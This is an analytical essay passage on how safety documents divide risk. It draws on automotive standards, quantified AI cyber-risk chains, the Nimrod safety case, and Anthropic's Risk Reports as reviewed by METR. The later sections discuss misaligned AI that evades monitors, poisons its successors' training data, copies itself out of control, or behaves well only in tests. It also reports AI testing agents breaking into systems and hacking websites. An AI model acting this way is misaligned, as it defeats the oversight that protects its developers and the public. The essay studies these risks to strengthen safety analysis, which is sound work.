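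A securities filing is close to a safety document with a single stakeholder, the investor. In 365 of the 951 cases where companies had disclosed the right type of risk, the relevant passages named only the company itself as harmed. The study supports the idea that documents written for one party leave out harms to others. It is weaker evidence that the companies overlooked those harms, because the law didn't require companies to disclose risks that would never matter to an investor. Every company also wrote under the same rules, so the study can't show what a different scheme would have added.

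In their filings, companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving systems they only provided, and for 24% of those involving systems they only deployed. Deployers may think less about AI risks, or they may cover them with general warnings about defective products, as the researchers suggest.

### Whether affected people find harms that engineers miss

Defenders of stakeholder schemes can accept most of this and reply that asking who is affected brings up harms no engineer would list. The Turkish news outlets are a good example. A search algorithm can ruin a newspaper while working exactly as its engineers intended, so an editor would immediately name a danger that someone looking for malfunctions would miss.

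The reply makes one claim about putting "news outlets" on a list and another about having an editor take part. In an experiment on perspective-based reading by Regnell and colleagues, students who read a document as a user, designer or tester found much the same defects, which gives some reason to doubt the first claim. But those students were looking for errors in a specification, and none of them read it as an outsider whom the system might harm.

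The second claim is more plausible, and an example with invented figures shows why it could matter so much. Each engineer has a 30% chance of naming a technical hazard and a 2% chance of naming a harm that usually only patients notice. For each patient, the chances are reversed. Everyone works independently.

| Type of harm | Four engineers | Five engineers | Four engineers and a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
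| Technical hazard | 76% | 83% | 76% |
| Harm that patients notice | 8% | 10% | 35% |

Adding a fifth engineer barely improves the chance of finding a harm that falls in the engineers' shared blind spot, while adding one patient more than quadruples it. If real groups behaved like this, the pattern would meet the definition of systematic neglect.

A fair experiment would compare the last two columns, because any extra person is likely to find something. It would also need a group of engineers with a written list of affected people, to separate the effect of the heading from that of the patient's participation. Allmendinger and colleagues did not set out to make this comparison. Their results show which harms companies left out of their filings, but not whether the people harmed would have named those harms in advance.

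Patients would have blind spots too. Someone with a penicillin allergy might well ask how the new admission tool will get that information, and answering the question would reveal the fault. But the patient has never heard of the pharmacy database, and the hospital's staff don't know what the form shows when the notes don't mention an allergy. To answer the question, someone would have to trace the allergy record from the database to the doctor's screen.

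## Documents organized by worked scenario

The allergy's route from the pharmacy database to the doctor's screen is a *worked scenario*, a chain of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm. A hazard, such as the words "No known allergies" on the form, is only one link in that chain. A scenario need not include a probability, unlike a forecast, which estimates how likely an outcome is but may not explain how it would come about. The inspection experiments used the word "scenarios" in a different sense.

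A scenario can follow a risk wherever it goes, but someone has to imagine the chain before anyone can write it down.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Every part works as designed, but the design isn't good enough for that road. ISO calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. Other standards cover broken parts and cyberattacks.

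ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car stops for a queue, as it did in testing | The car copes with an odd vehicle that nobody tested |
| Hazardous | The car brakes for a sign that testers have identified | The car makes a mistake that nobody has seen yet |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They use analysis, simulation and test drives to find triggering conditions, which moves scenarios from unknown to known. They then improve the system or restrict where it can operate. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the goal is to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring cars after sale. ISO began work on a second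 edition in July 2026.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the original part of this approach is that it explicitly addresses unknown, unsafe scenarios. None of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had a comparable commitment.

Unknown scenarios can be hard to find even when a document has a heading for them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering conditions have a "heavy tail", meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of rare ones, finding enough of them may cost too much. Suppose there are 10,000 triggering conditions and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. Together they cause an incident every 10,000 miles. A test fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet only about 950 of them. Even if engineers fix all 950, so that the car handles every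 known scenario, it will still have an incident about every 11,000 miles.

### Multiplying out a chain

AI developers also build scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how these members map pathways from a model to a severe outcome. They start with a broad danger and narrow it to particular attackers, tasks and abilities.

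In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should also estimate how likely and how harmful each pathway is. They point out that a model's abilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. No one can tell from a test score for hacking skill how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a way to produce such estimates and apply it to cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. To estimate the chance of success, they break the attack into steps and ask experts about each. They do this first for attackers without AI and then for attackers whose AI can solve benchmark tasks of increasing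 difficulty.

The invented example below follows a criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's patient records to ransom.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gang gets around an AI model's safeguards | 80% | 80% |
| 2. With the model's help, it tricks an employee into revealing a password | 50% | 40% |
| 3. It gets from the employee's account into the records system | 50% | 20% |
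| 4. It locks the backups as well as the records | 50% | 10% |
| 5. A patient comes to harm before the hospital restores the records | 40% | 4% |

The chance of the whole chain is the product of its steps:

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × *p₃* × *p₄* × *p₅* = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%.

If ten gangs each try five times a year, hospitals should expect two such attacks a year.

Now suppose the modelers forgot that the company that services the hospital's scanners has its own connection to the records system. A gang that tries this route has a 50% chance of getting in, without needing anyone's password. The original route through steps 2 and 3 has a 25% chance. If gangs try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

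1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.50) = 62.5%.

The other three steps are the same for both routes, so the chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, and hospitals should expect five attacks a year. The original model's estimate was too low by more than half, even though every number in it was right.

The omission also distorts the choice of safeguards. Suppose training would halve the chance that an employee reveals a password. That cuts the risk from 4% to 2% in the incomplete model, but only from 10% to 9% in the complete one. The hospital might buy the training, believe it had halved the danger, and leave the scanner company's connection unchanged.

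Modelers can allow for forgotten routes with a *leak term*, an extra probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't include. It does the same job as the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree. In the hospital example, the leak term would have to be 6.25%, which is larger than the 4% for the whole chain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, and they don't claim to have included every route. That is a fair choice for a first attempt, but their results leave out any risk from routes they didn't model. Pruning bias suggests that experts asked to estimate the term would probably set it too low.

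Expert review may not catch the omission either. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it was only one expert. But they didn't test whether he would notice a missing route, which the mechanics struggled to do.

Adding more steps can make the problem worse. Murray and colleagues note that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of a model's abilities, but each split commits the modeler to specific pathways and so misses others. Asking only how often gangs get into hospital records might have produced an estimate based on past break-ins, including those through suppliers. The researchers therefore avoid splitting a step when there is good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

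### Stories that nobody writes

The argument that scenario schemes lead to neglect starts from the fact that people can write only the stories they imagine. Any list has the same limit, but a broad heading such as "cyber" includes the scanner company's connection even if nobody has thought of it, while a story about a stolen password does not.

This matters most when a framework's obligations depend on its scenarios, as they do in Meta's. A model might not meet any threshold if it helped someone reach one of the outcomes in Meta's framework by a route that the framework's threat scenarios don't cover.

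Writers also have to leave out most possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They narrowed these down by asking which were plausible, which had been common in the past, and where AI would help the most. They added a few novel elements for variety but acknowledge a bias towards historically common scenarios. They give an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI worms as an example of what they might miss.

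They suggest that the bias may be justified because they were looking only twelve months ahead, and new kinds of attack would probably be a small share of the total in that period. But within about eight months, OpenAI disclosed the break-in by AI testing agents that contributed to Astra's delay. One incident doesn't show that such attacks are common, but it suggests that a year is a long time to rely on past attacks as a guide in this field.

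Some harms are hard to write as scenarios. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for labor market disruption or other diffuse risks that spread through society over time. The method needs an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The slow loss of diagnostic skill among junior doctors has no attacker and doesn't happen at any one moment, so an analyst looking for chains of events could easily miss it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also usually require a "credible pathway" to extreme harm, though that pathway may be unlikely, and OpenAI similarly requires a risk to be plausible.

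### When detail makes a story more convincing

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. But details can make the story *seem* more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction error, and in 1983 they published an experiment on whether it affects forecasts.

Their subjects included 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension. The table gives the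 average (geometric mean) estimates for this pair and two others.

| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| 245 students | A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1%, with an earthquake in California as the cause |

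Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate. Many of them had used scenarios in their work, so experience with the technique did not prevent the error.

It is not clear which estimates were wrong. Each person saw only one version, and someone asked only about the suspension may have thought of no reason for it and guessed too low. If so, the story corrected an oversight. People who saw a pruned fault tree made a similar mistake when they judged a car less likely to fail to start. Whichever estimates were wrong, people gave an outcome more weight when it came with a cause. Readers of a safety document may likewise give more weight to a harm with a story than to an equally likely harm without one.

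This evidence is better than the evidence for stage or stakeholder schemes, because comparable people judged the same outcome with and without a story. But it concerns only underweighting, and the subjects were forecasting world events, not reviewing a system they knew.

Step-by-step models offer some protection against judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When asked for percentages, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. That fell to 11% among students who were asked about 100 particular men and who first estimated how many of them were over 55. Estimating the parts separately seems to remind people that the combination can't be more common than either part. A modeler who multiplies the probabilities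 of the steps in a chain can't make this error within that chain, because the product is never larger than its smallest factor.

But modelers still choose which chains to build partly by how plausible they seem, before multiplying any probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favor outcomes reached through a few likely steps over those reachable in many unlikely ways. For example, a chain of five steps with a 70% chance each has a 17% chance of success, while twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each have an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. The chain makes a convincing story, but a team would probably reject the twenty routes one at a time, even though together they are about as dangerous.

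### Estimating the unseen part

It may seem impossible to measure what nobody has seen, but statisticians have a way to do it under the right conditions. Suppose engineers take a random sample of 200 incidents from ordinary driving and sort them by triggering condition. Twelve of the types occur only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet seen is

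(types seen once) ÷ (observations) = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

If we shuffle the 200 incidents, the chance that the last one's type doesn't appear among the other 199 is 12 in 200, because twelve types were seen only once. The next incident on the road should be of a new type about as often.

The estimate would have given a clear warning in the heavy-tail example. The fleet would have about 1,000 incidents in 10 million miles, of which about 905 would each be the only one of its type. The engineers would therefore correctly expect about 90% of future incidents to have causes they hadn't seen.

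Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to machine learning. They ask how much of a system's future use will fall into types of situation with too few examples in the data, including none. In data from wearable motion sensors, they found that about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five examples. They got about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and took this as a sign that the method works across fields.

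The agreement may mainly reflect how finely Pal and colleagues divided the data. In one of their sensor datasets, they started with 14 activities, such as walking. Dividing these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types, and more of the data fell into types with few examples. The 95% figure came from a still finer division. The driving example has the same weakness. If the twelve types seen once include "glare at dawn" and "glare at dusk", an engineer could merge them into "low sun". That type has occurred twice, so ten types have occurred once, and the estimate falls from 6% to 5% although the car is no safer.

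The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the unseen cases would be. The missing 6% might be only harmless jolts, or it might include a fatal crash. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by its consequences, but nobody can directly weight a type that hasn't been seen.

A more basic problem is that the estimate assumes each observation is an independent draw from actual use, but people mostly invent the scenarios for frontier AI. A team in a workshop usually avoids repeating itself, so if it writes 50 different scenarios, each appears once and the formula gives 50 ÷ 50, or 100% unseen. If the team then writes a second version of each scenario, the formula gives zero, but neither figure measures how much of actual use the scenarios miss.

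Having people work separately helps a little. Suppose many engineers independently submit 200 scenarios in total, and only twelve appear exactly once. The next suggestion from a similar engineer then has about a 6% chance of being new. This estimate helps decide when to stop asking engineers, but it covers only scenarios that engineers would think of. If only patients would notice a harm, no engineer will submit it, and the estimate will be 6% whether there is one such harm or a hundred.

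Records of real incidents are closer to a sample from use, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may overrepresent events that attract the most public attention. Attackers also look for another route when one is closed, so even a perfect sample of last year's attacks may predict next year's poorly. For now, the Good–Turing estimate suits cars on the road much better than threats from frontier AI.

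### Following a risk across boundaries

Scenarios are good at following a risk across stages, parts and people, which the headings of the other schemes tend to separate. ISO gives the example of a car that steers itself on highways while the driver watches the road and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if the driver is inattentive, the camera fails to detect it, and the car steers the wrong way. An analyst who lists weaknesses by part might record the camera and the steering on separate pages, and one who works from a list of people might record only the driver. A scenario includes all three and shows that fixing any one of them would prevent the accident. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, uses sequences of events for a similar purpose.

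A scenario can also account for the risk from combined abilities. A modeler who had written the laboratory step and the supplier step as one chain would have caught the all-round model that stayed below both thresholds. Murray and colleagues list this as one of the main benefits of risk modeling, since an ability that is tolerable alone may not be when combined with another.

To get these benefits, the writer needs to know about every link. In the allergy case, the application builder and the hospital's staff each know about only some of the links, so they would have to write the scenario together.

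## Safety cases, and how an argument can be divided

Whereas a scenario describes how harm could happen, a safety case is an argument that harm won't happen or is unlikely enough to accept, so its writer has to divide up an argument.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the triage tool ranks heart patients accurately". The *evidence* might be a test on 500 heart patients. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because those 500 resemble the patients the hospital will treat. Reviewers can check a test result fairly easily, but even a perfect result would prove little if the hospital's patients differed from those tested.

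No single test can support a claim as broad as "the tool is acceptably safe", so the writer breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

### One claim divided in three ways

Suppose the developer of the triage tool claims that using it will not make any urgent patient wait dangerously long. As a precaution, the developer built the tool so that it can only move patients up from the places nurses gave them in the queue.

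| Division | Smaller claims | Linking claim | What the linking claim could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hazard | Serious ranking errors are rare; the hospital can cope if the tool crashes; nurses keep checking the queue | These are all the ways the tool could delay an urgent patient | A replacement tool scores urgency on the opposite scale |
| By stage | The requirements, data, training, testing and installation were each adequate | If every stage was adequate, the tool is safe in use | A heart hospital has far more patients on beta blockers than the test data |
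| By reason | The tool is unable to move anyone down the queue | A tool that can't move anyone down can't delay anyone | Moving one patient up pushes others back |

Each division needs a *linking claim* that the smaller claims are together enough to establish the top one. If the division omits a risk, this linking claim is wrong, and the top claim can be false even though every smaller claim is true and well supported. In the last row, the tool works exactly as the developer says, but a patient in fourth place still drops to seventh if the tool moves three others ahead.

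The best-known method for building a safety case stage by stage is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern. For example, they have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the safety requirements.

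This is better than a bare list of stages, because the requirements connect one stage to the next. A developer who had written the requirement "must work for patients on beta blockers" would have to show that the data, the model and the tests all met it. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements taken from an earlier hazard analysis of the whole system, and a description of where the system will operate. If the description leaves out heart hospitals, the developer can complete all six stages properly and still miss the risk.

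Safety cases for frontier AI are commonly divided by reason. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer and colleagues distinguish four reasons to think a system won't cause a catastrophe. It may be unable to cause one, outside controls may prevent it from causing one, it may be trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or credible AI advisers may judge it safe. Unlike hazards or stages, reasons can back each other up, so a case divided this way may survive as long as one reason holds. A case divided by hazard fails if any one hazard is out of control.

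Simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on the linking claim. Suppose a case has five smaller claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, and a linking claim with a 20% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum:

5 × 1% + 20% = 25%.

If the developer spends a year on better tests and cuts the 1% to 0.1%, the limit falls only to 20.5%. Yet most of such a case would probably be about the tests, because it is much clearer how to test a ranking than how to test whether a list is complete.

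### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank.

The danger had built up over decades. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it about ten years later, and made the in-flight refueling equipment permanent in about 1989. The risk was therefore both cross-stage and emergent, the type that a list of hazards is expected to miss.

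The Nimrod safety case listed the danger of fuel pipes running close to hot-air ducts as Hazard H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2004. Its analysts divided the aircraft into physical zones and looked for hazards in each one, so pipes and ducts that ran close together came under the same heading even though they belonged to different systems.

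But BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives presented the work as complete without disclosing the scale of these gaps. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly. The Ministry of Defence's own team then dealt with the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

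So the failure came mostly from how people filled in the structure. Dividing the aircraft into zones had led the analysts to the right hazard, but the people responsible then gave it too little weight. The structure was also partly at fault, because it allowed a case to pass as finished while many of its entries were still open. With so many hazards unresolved, the linking claim that the aircraft was safe because its hazards were under control was plainly unsupported. Anyone could have seen this by counting the open entries, but dividing the aircraft differently would not have made people do so.

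### Looking for evidence that a system is safe

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and look for every way it could cause harm.

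The Nimrod team's attitude fits Leveson's description well. It is weaker evidence that the safety case caused the attitude, because people had believed the aircraft was safe long before anyone asked them to write one. Much of the Nimrod case was also a hazard log, which starts from possible harms as Leveson recommends, and people who already believed the aircraft was safe filled that in badly too. An experimenter could test her argument by asking one group of engineers to argue that a system is safe and another to argue that it is unsafe, then comparing the faults each group found.

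Some supporters of safety cases accept the danger and have changed the method to deal with it. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University have the writer record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt the case, and then try to eliminate each one. A defeater can attack any part of the case:

| What it attacks | Example from the triage tool |
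|---|---|
| The claim | The tool ranked a patient with a heart attack as not urgent |
| The evidence | The test labels came from the same rule the model had learned |
| The argument | The patients in the test don't resemble the hospital's patients |

Confidence in a claim then depends on how many of its known defeaters the writer has eliminated. This rewards writers for raising doubts they can answer and keeps any remaining doubts visible. Under this approach, the Nimrod safety case could not have passed while hazard H73 was unresolved.

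The count is easy to misread, though. A team that answers nine trivial doubts but can't answer a serious one has still eliminated nine out of ten. The count also leaves out any defeater that nobody has thought of, so the list of defeaters may be incomplete too. The method does provide an obvious place to write "there may be other ways to delay a patient". A reviewer who gains nothing from approving the tool is the person most likely to turn that into something specific.

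### Anthropic's move from thresholds to Risk Reports

The frontier safety frameworks discussed so far mostly attach safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic's did too, from its first version in September 2023. The company implied that it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had reached one of these thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying only on those assessments, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

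Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It still contains thresholds, but at each one Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" about the remaining danger. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because such lists were "overly rigid".

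It does not promise to follow all these recommendations on its own, since it thinks pausing while less careful rivals carried on could make the world less safe. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to set out:

- how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess
- the evidence about its models and safeguards
- how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it
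- what has changed since the previous report

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A Risk Report weakens that incentive, because raising a rating from "very low" to "low" doesn't automatically trigger anything. This makes it easier to be candid about a risk, but also easier to carry on regardless. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the loss of the pause commitment at first, but came to think that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't keep.

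The rewrite also changed which risks the policy covers. Anthropic added sabotage by its own models to those risks, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund say the new policy did not explain these removals, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

### How Anthropic divided its August report

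Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is divided first by hazard. Its three main headings are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Under misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, most of which are reasons why a catastrophe is unlikely.

The core of the argument sorts misalignment by whether the company has reason to think it exists and by how widely it shows up. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behavior across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The table gives Anthropic's judgment of each type, with the claim number in brackets.

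| Type of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (2) | Likely (5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (3) | Somewhat likely (6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (4) | Likely (5) |

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how these fit together. For each type, the risk is the chance that it occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over the three types:

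*R* = *p₁h₁u₁* + *p₂h₂u₂* + *p₃h₃u₃*.

These three types cover all misalignment by definition, because misalignment is either known or unknown, and unknown misalignment is either pervasive or not. But everything Anthropic hasn't thought of falls under "unknown", and the company still has to estimate *p*, *h* and *u* there, so completeness doesn't fully solve the problem of the linking claim. For unknown, context-dependent misalignment, Mowshowitz thinks the evidence is little more than the company's past experience. He also points out that the narrow condition could be "you are confident you are not in training" or in a test. A model that is misaligned only under that condition might behave well in every test and badly in much of its real work.

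The estimates also rely on a list of pathways to catastrophe, which is not guaranteed to be complete by definition. Anthropic names eight, including a model that poisons the training data of its successors and one that copies itself out of the company's control. Claim 7 is that this "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic states this linking claim openly and numbers it, which is unusually helpful because critics can see exactly what to challenge.

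Mowshowitz objects by comparing the list of eight pathways to a test set in machine learning. Developers test a model on examples it did not train on, because success on the training examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Similarly, if Anthropic designed its defenses with these eight pathways in mind, their success against the eight is poor evidence that they would stop a ninth. This seems right to me, though some defenses, such as monitoring everything a model does, should also work against pathways that nobody listed.

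Mowshowitz also objects to the scope. The misalignment section covers deliberate harm by a model and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks most of the harm in the events leading up to the break-in by OpenAI's testing agents was incidental, including damage to the company's training process. An argument limited to deliberate harm could be sound and still leave out such an incident.

Another weakness is that the claims depend on each other. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, such as reasoning that leaves no trace for monitors to read. Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if this one did. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company has three reasons to expect no catastrophe: the model can't cause one, it has no motive to, and monitors would catch it. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent,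 the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has covert capabilities that would let it cause a catastrophe, fool the tests of its motives, and evade the monitors. The chance that all three reasons fail is then at least 5%, or fifty times as high.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from misalignment is very low. The company rated the risk "low" instead, to allow for uncertainty about the argument itself. This allowance serves the same purpose as the leak term in a step-by-step risk model, but Anthropic doesn't derive it from an estimate of what the argument leaves out.

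Anthropic has changed this division more than once. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) began with general reasons, such as the model's weak reliability on very complex tasks. It did not find these sufficient on their own, so it also analyzed each main pathway to sabotage separately. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) organized its first claims by source of evidence, based on what earlier models and training methods suggested and what the alignment tests had found. Trying several divisions is a sensible way to look for omissions, since a risk that none of the general reasons covers may clearly belong to one of the pathways.

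### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training.

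They accepted the top claim but only part of the argument for it. This matters because inability is the reason that stops holding as models improve. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's case can "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible, but should include more evidence about monitoring and the models' motives as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this other evidence was not yet strong enough to replace the argument from inability.

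Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. The second criticism is arguably more serious, because readers learn very little from a "low" result if the method would probably return "low" whether the risk was low or high.

Some of their concern came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz reached a similar view from a published incident. In some of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet and in three cases hacked real websites. The company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

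The review also has limits. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

In an earlier review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) likewise agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. An outsider who asked only whether METR agreed with the rating would have been reassured each time and missed most of what the reviewers said.

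### Whether the new form exposed gaps

The clearest example of a gap that thresholds could hide is in automated R&D. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, partly because it had overlooked the danger from AI that speeds up research but can't yet fully automate it. A threshold at full automation makes that danger easy to overlook, since a company only has to establish whether its model has reached the threshold. Once Anthropic had to argue from "our models can't fully automate research" to "the risk is very low", reviewers could see that a step was missing.

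METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the subject in November, with much better access to the company's data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anyone using a framework with only thresholds would have had to treat these two findings as a contradiction, or at least as a reason to argue about the threshold. Anthropic has revised its definition of the R&D threshold twice since February, in April and July, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

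Another gap was unrelated to thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats took place on platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". That report was already in the new form, which argues for a level of risk, but making the argument did not reveal the omission. An older-style list of required controls might have revealed it, since an auditor could have used the list to check whether the filters were on everywhere.

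The new form did give Anthropic a place to record the correction. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased the risk in practice, partly because most of the chats were short, but it still raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". Under a threshold policy, it might have treated the same discovery as a breach to fix, without anyone revising their view of how safe the models had been.

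Outside reviewers also did much to expose the gaps in the R&D and misalignment arguments, but the policy seldom requires outside review. It mandates a full external review only when a report both covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and leaves so much out of the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. If a company used the same form but kept reviewers out, its argument would be just as well organized, but far fewer people would know where it was weak.

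Anthropic concluded from the missing filters that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The engineers who dismissed the Nimrod's open hazards, by contrast, believed that nothing important was missing because 30 years had passed without a disaster.

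## Emergent risks and analysis of the whole system

Every safety document discussed so far divides its subject into hazards, stages, people, stories or claims. Some engineers think the dividing is itself the problem, because an emergent risk won't be in any of the pieces, however carefully people choose them. They think safety analysis has to start from the whole system and have developed methods for doing this. Several researchers have compared the results with those of older methods.

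### The argument that division hides interactions

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An emergent risk belongs to the interactions between parts, not to any one part.
2. Dividing a system into parts removes those interactions from view.
3. So any scheme that divides a system will miss its emergent risks.

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, has long made a similar argument. In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that studying parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops. Any interactions must also be simple enough to examine two parts at a time. These conditions hold for an aircraft's weight, which engineers can find by adding up the weights of its pieces, but they often don't hold for safety.

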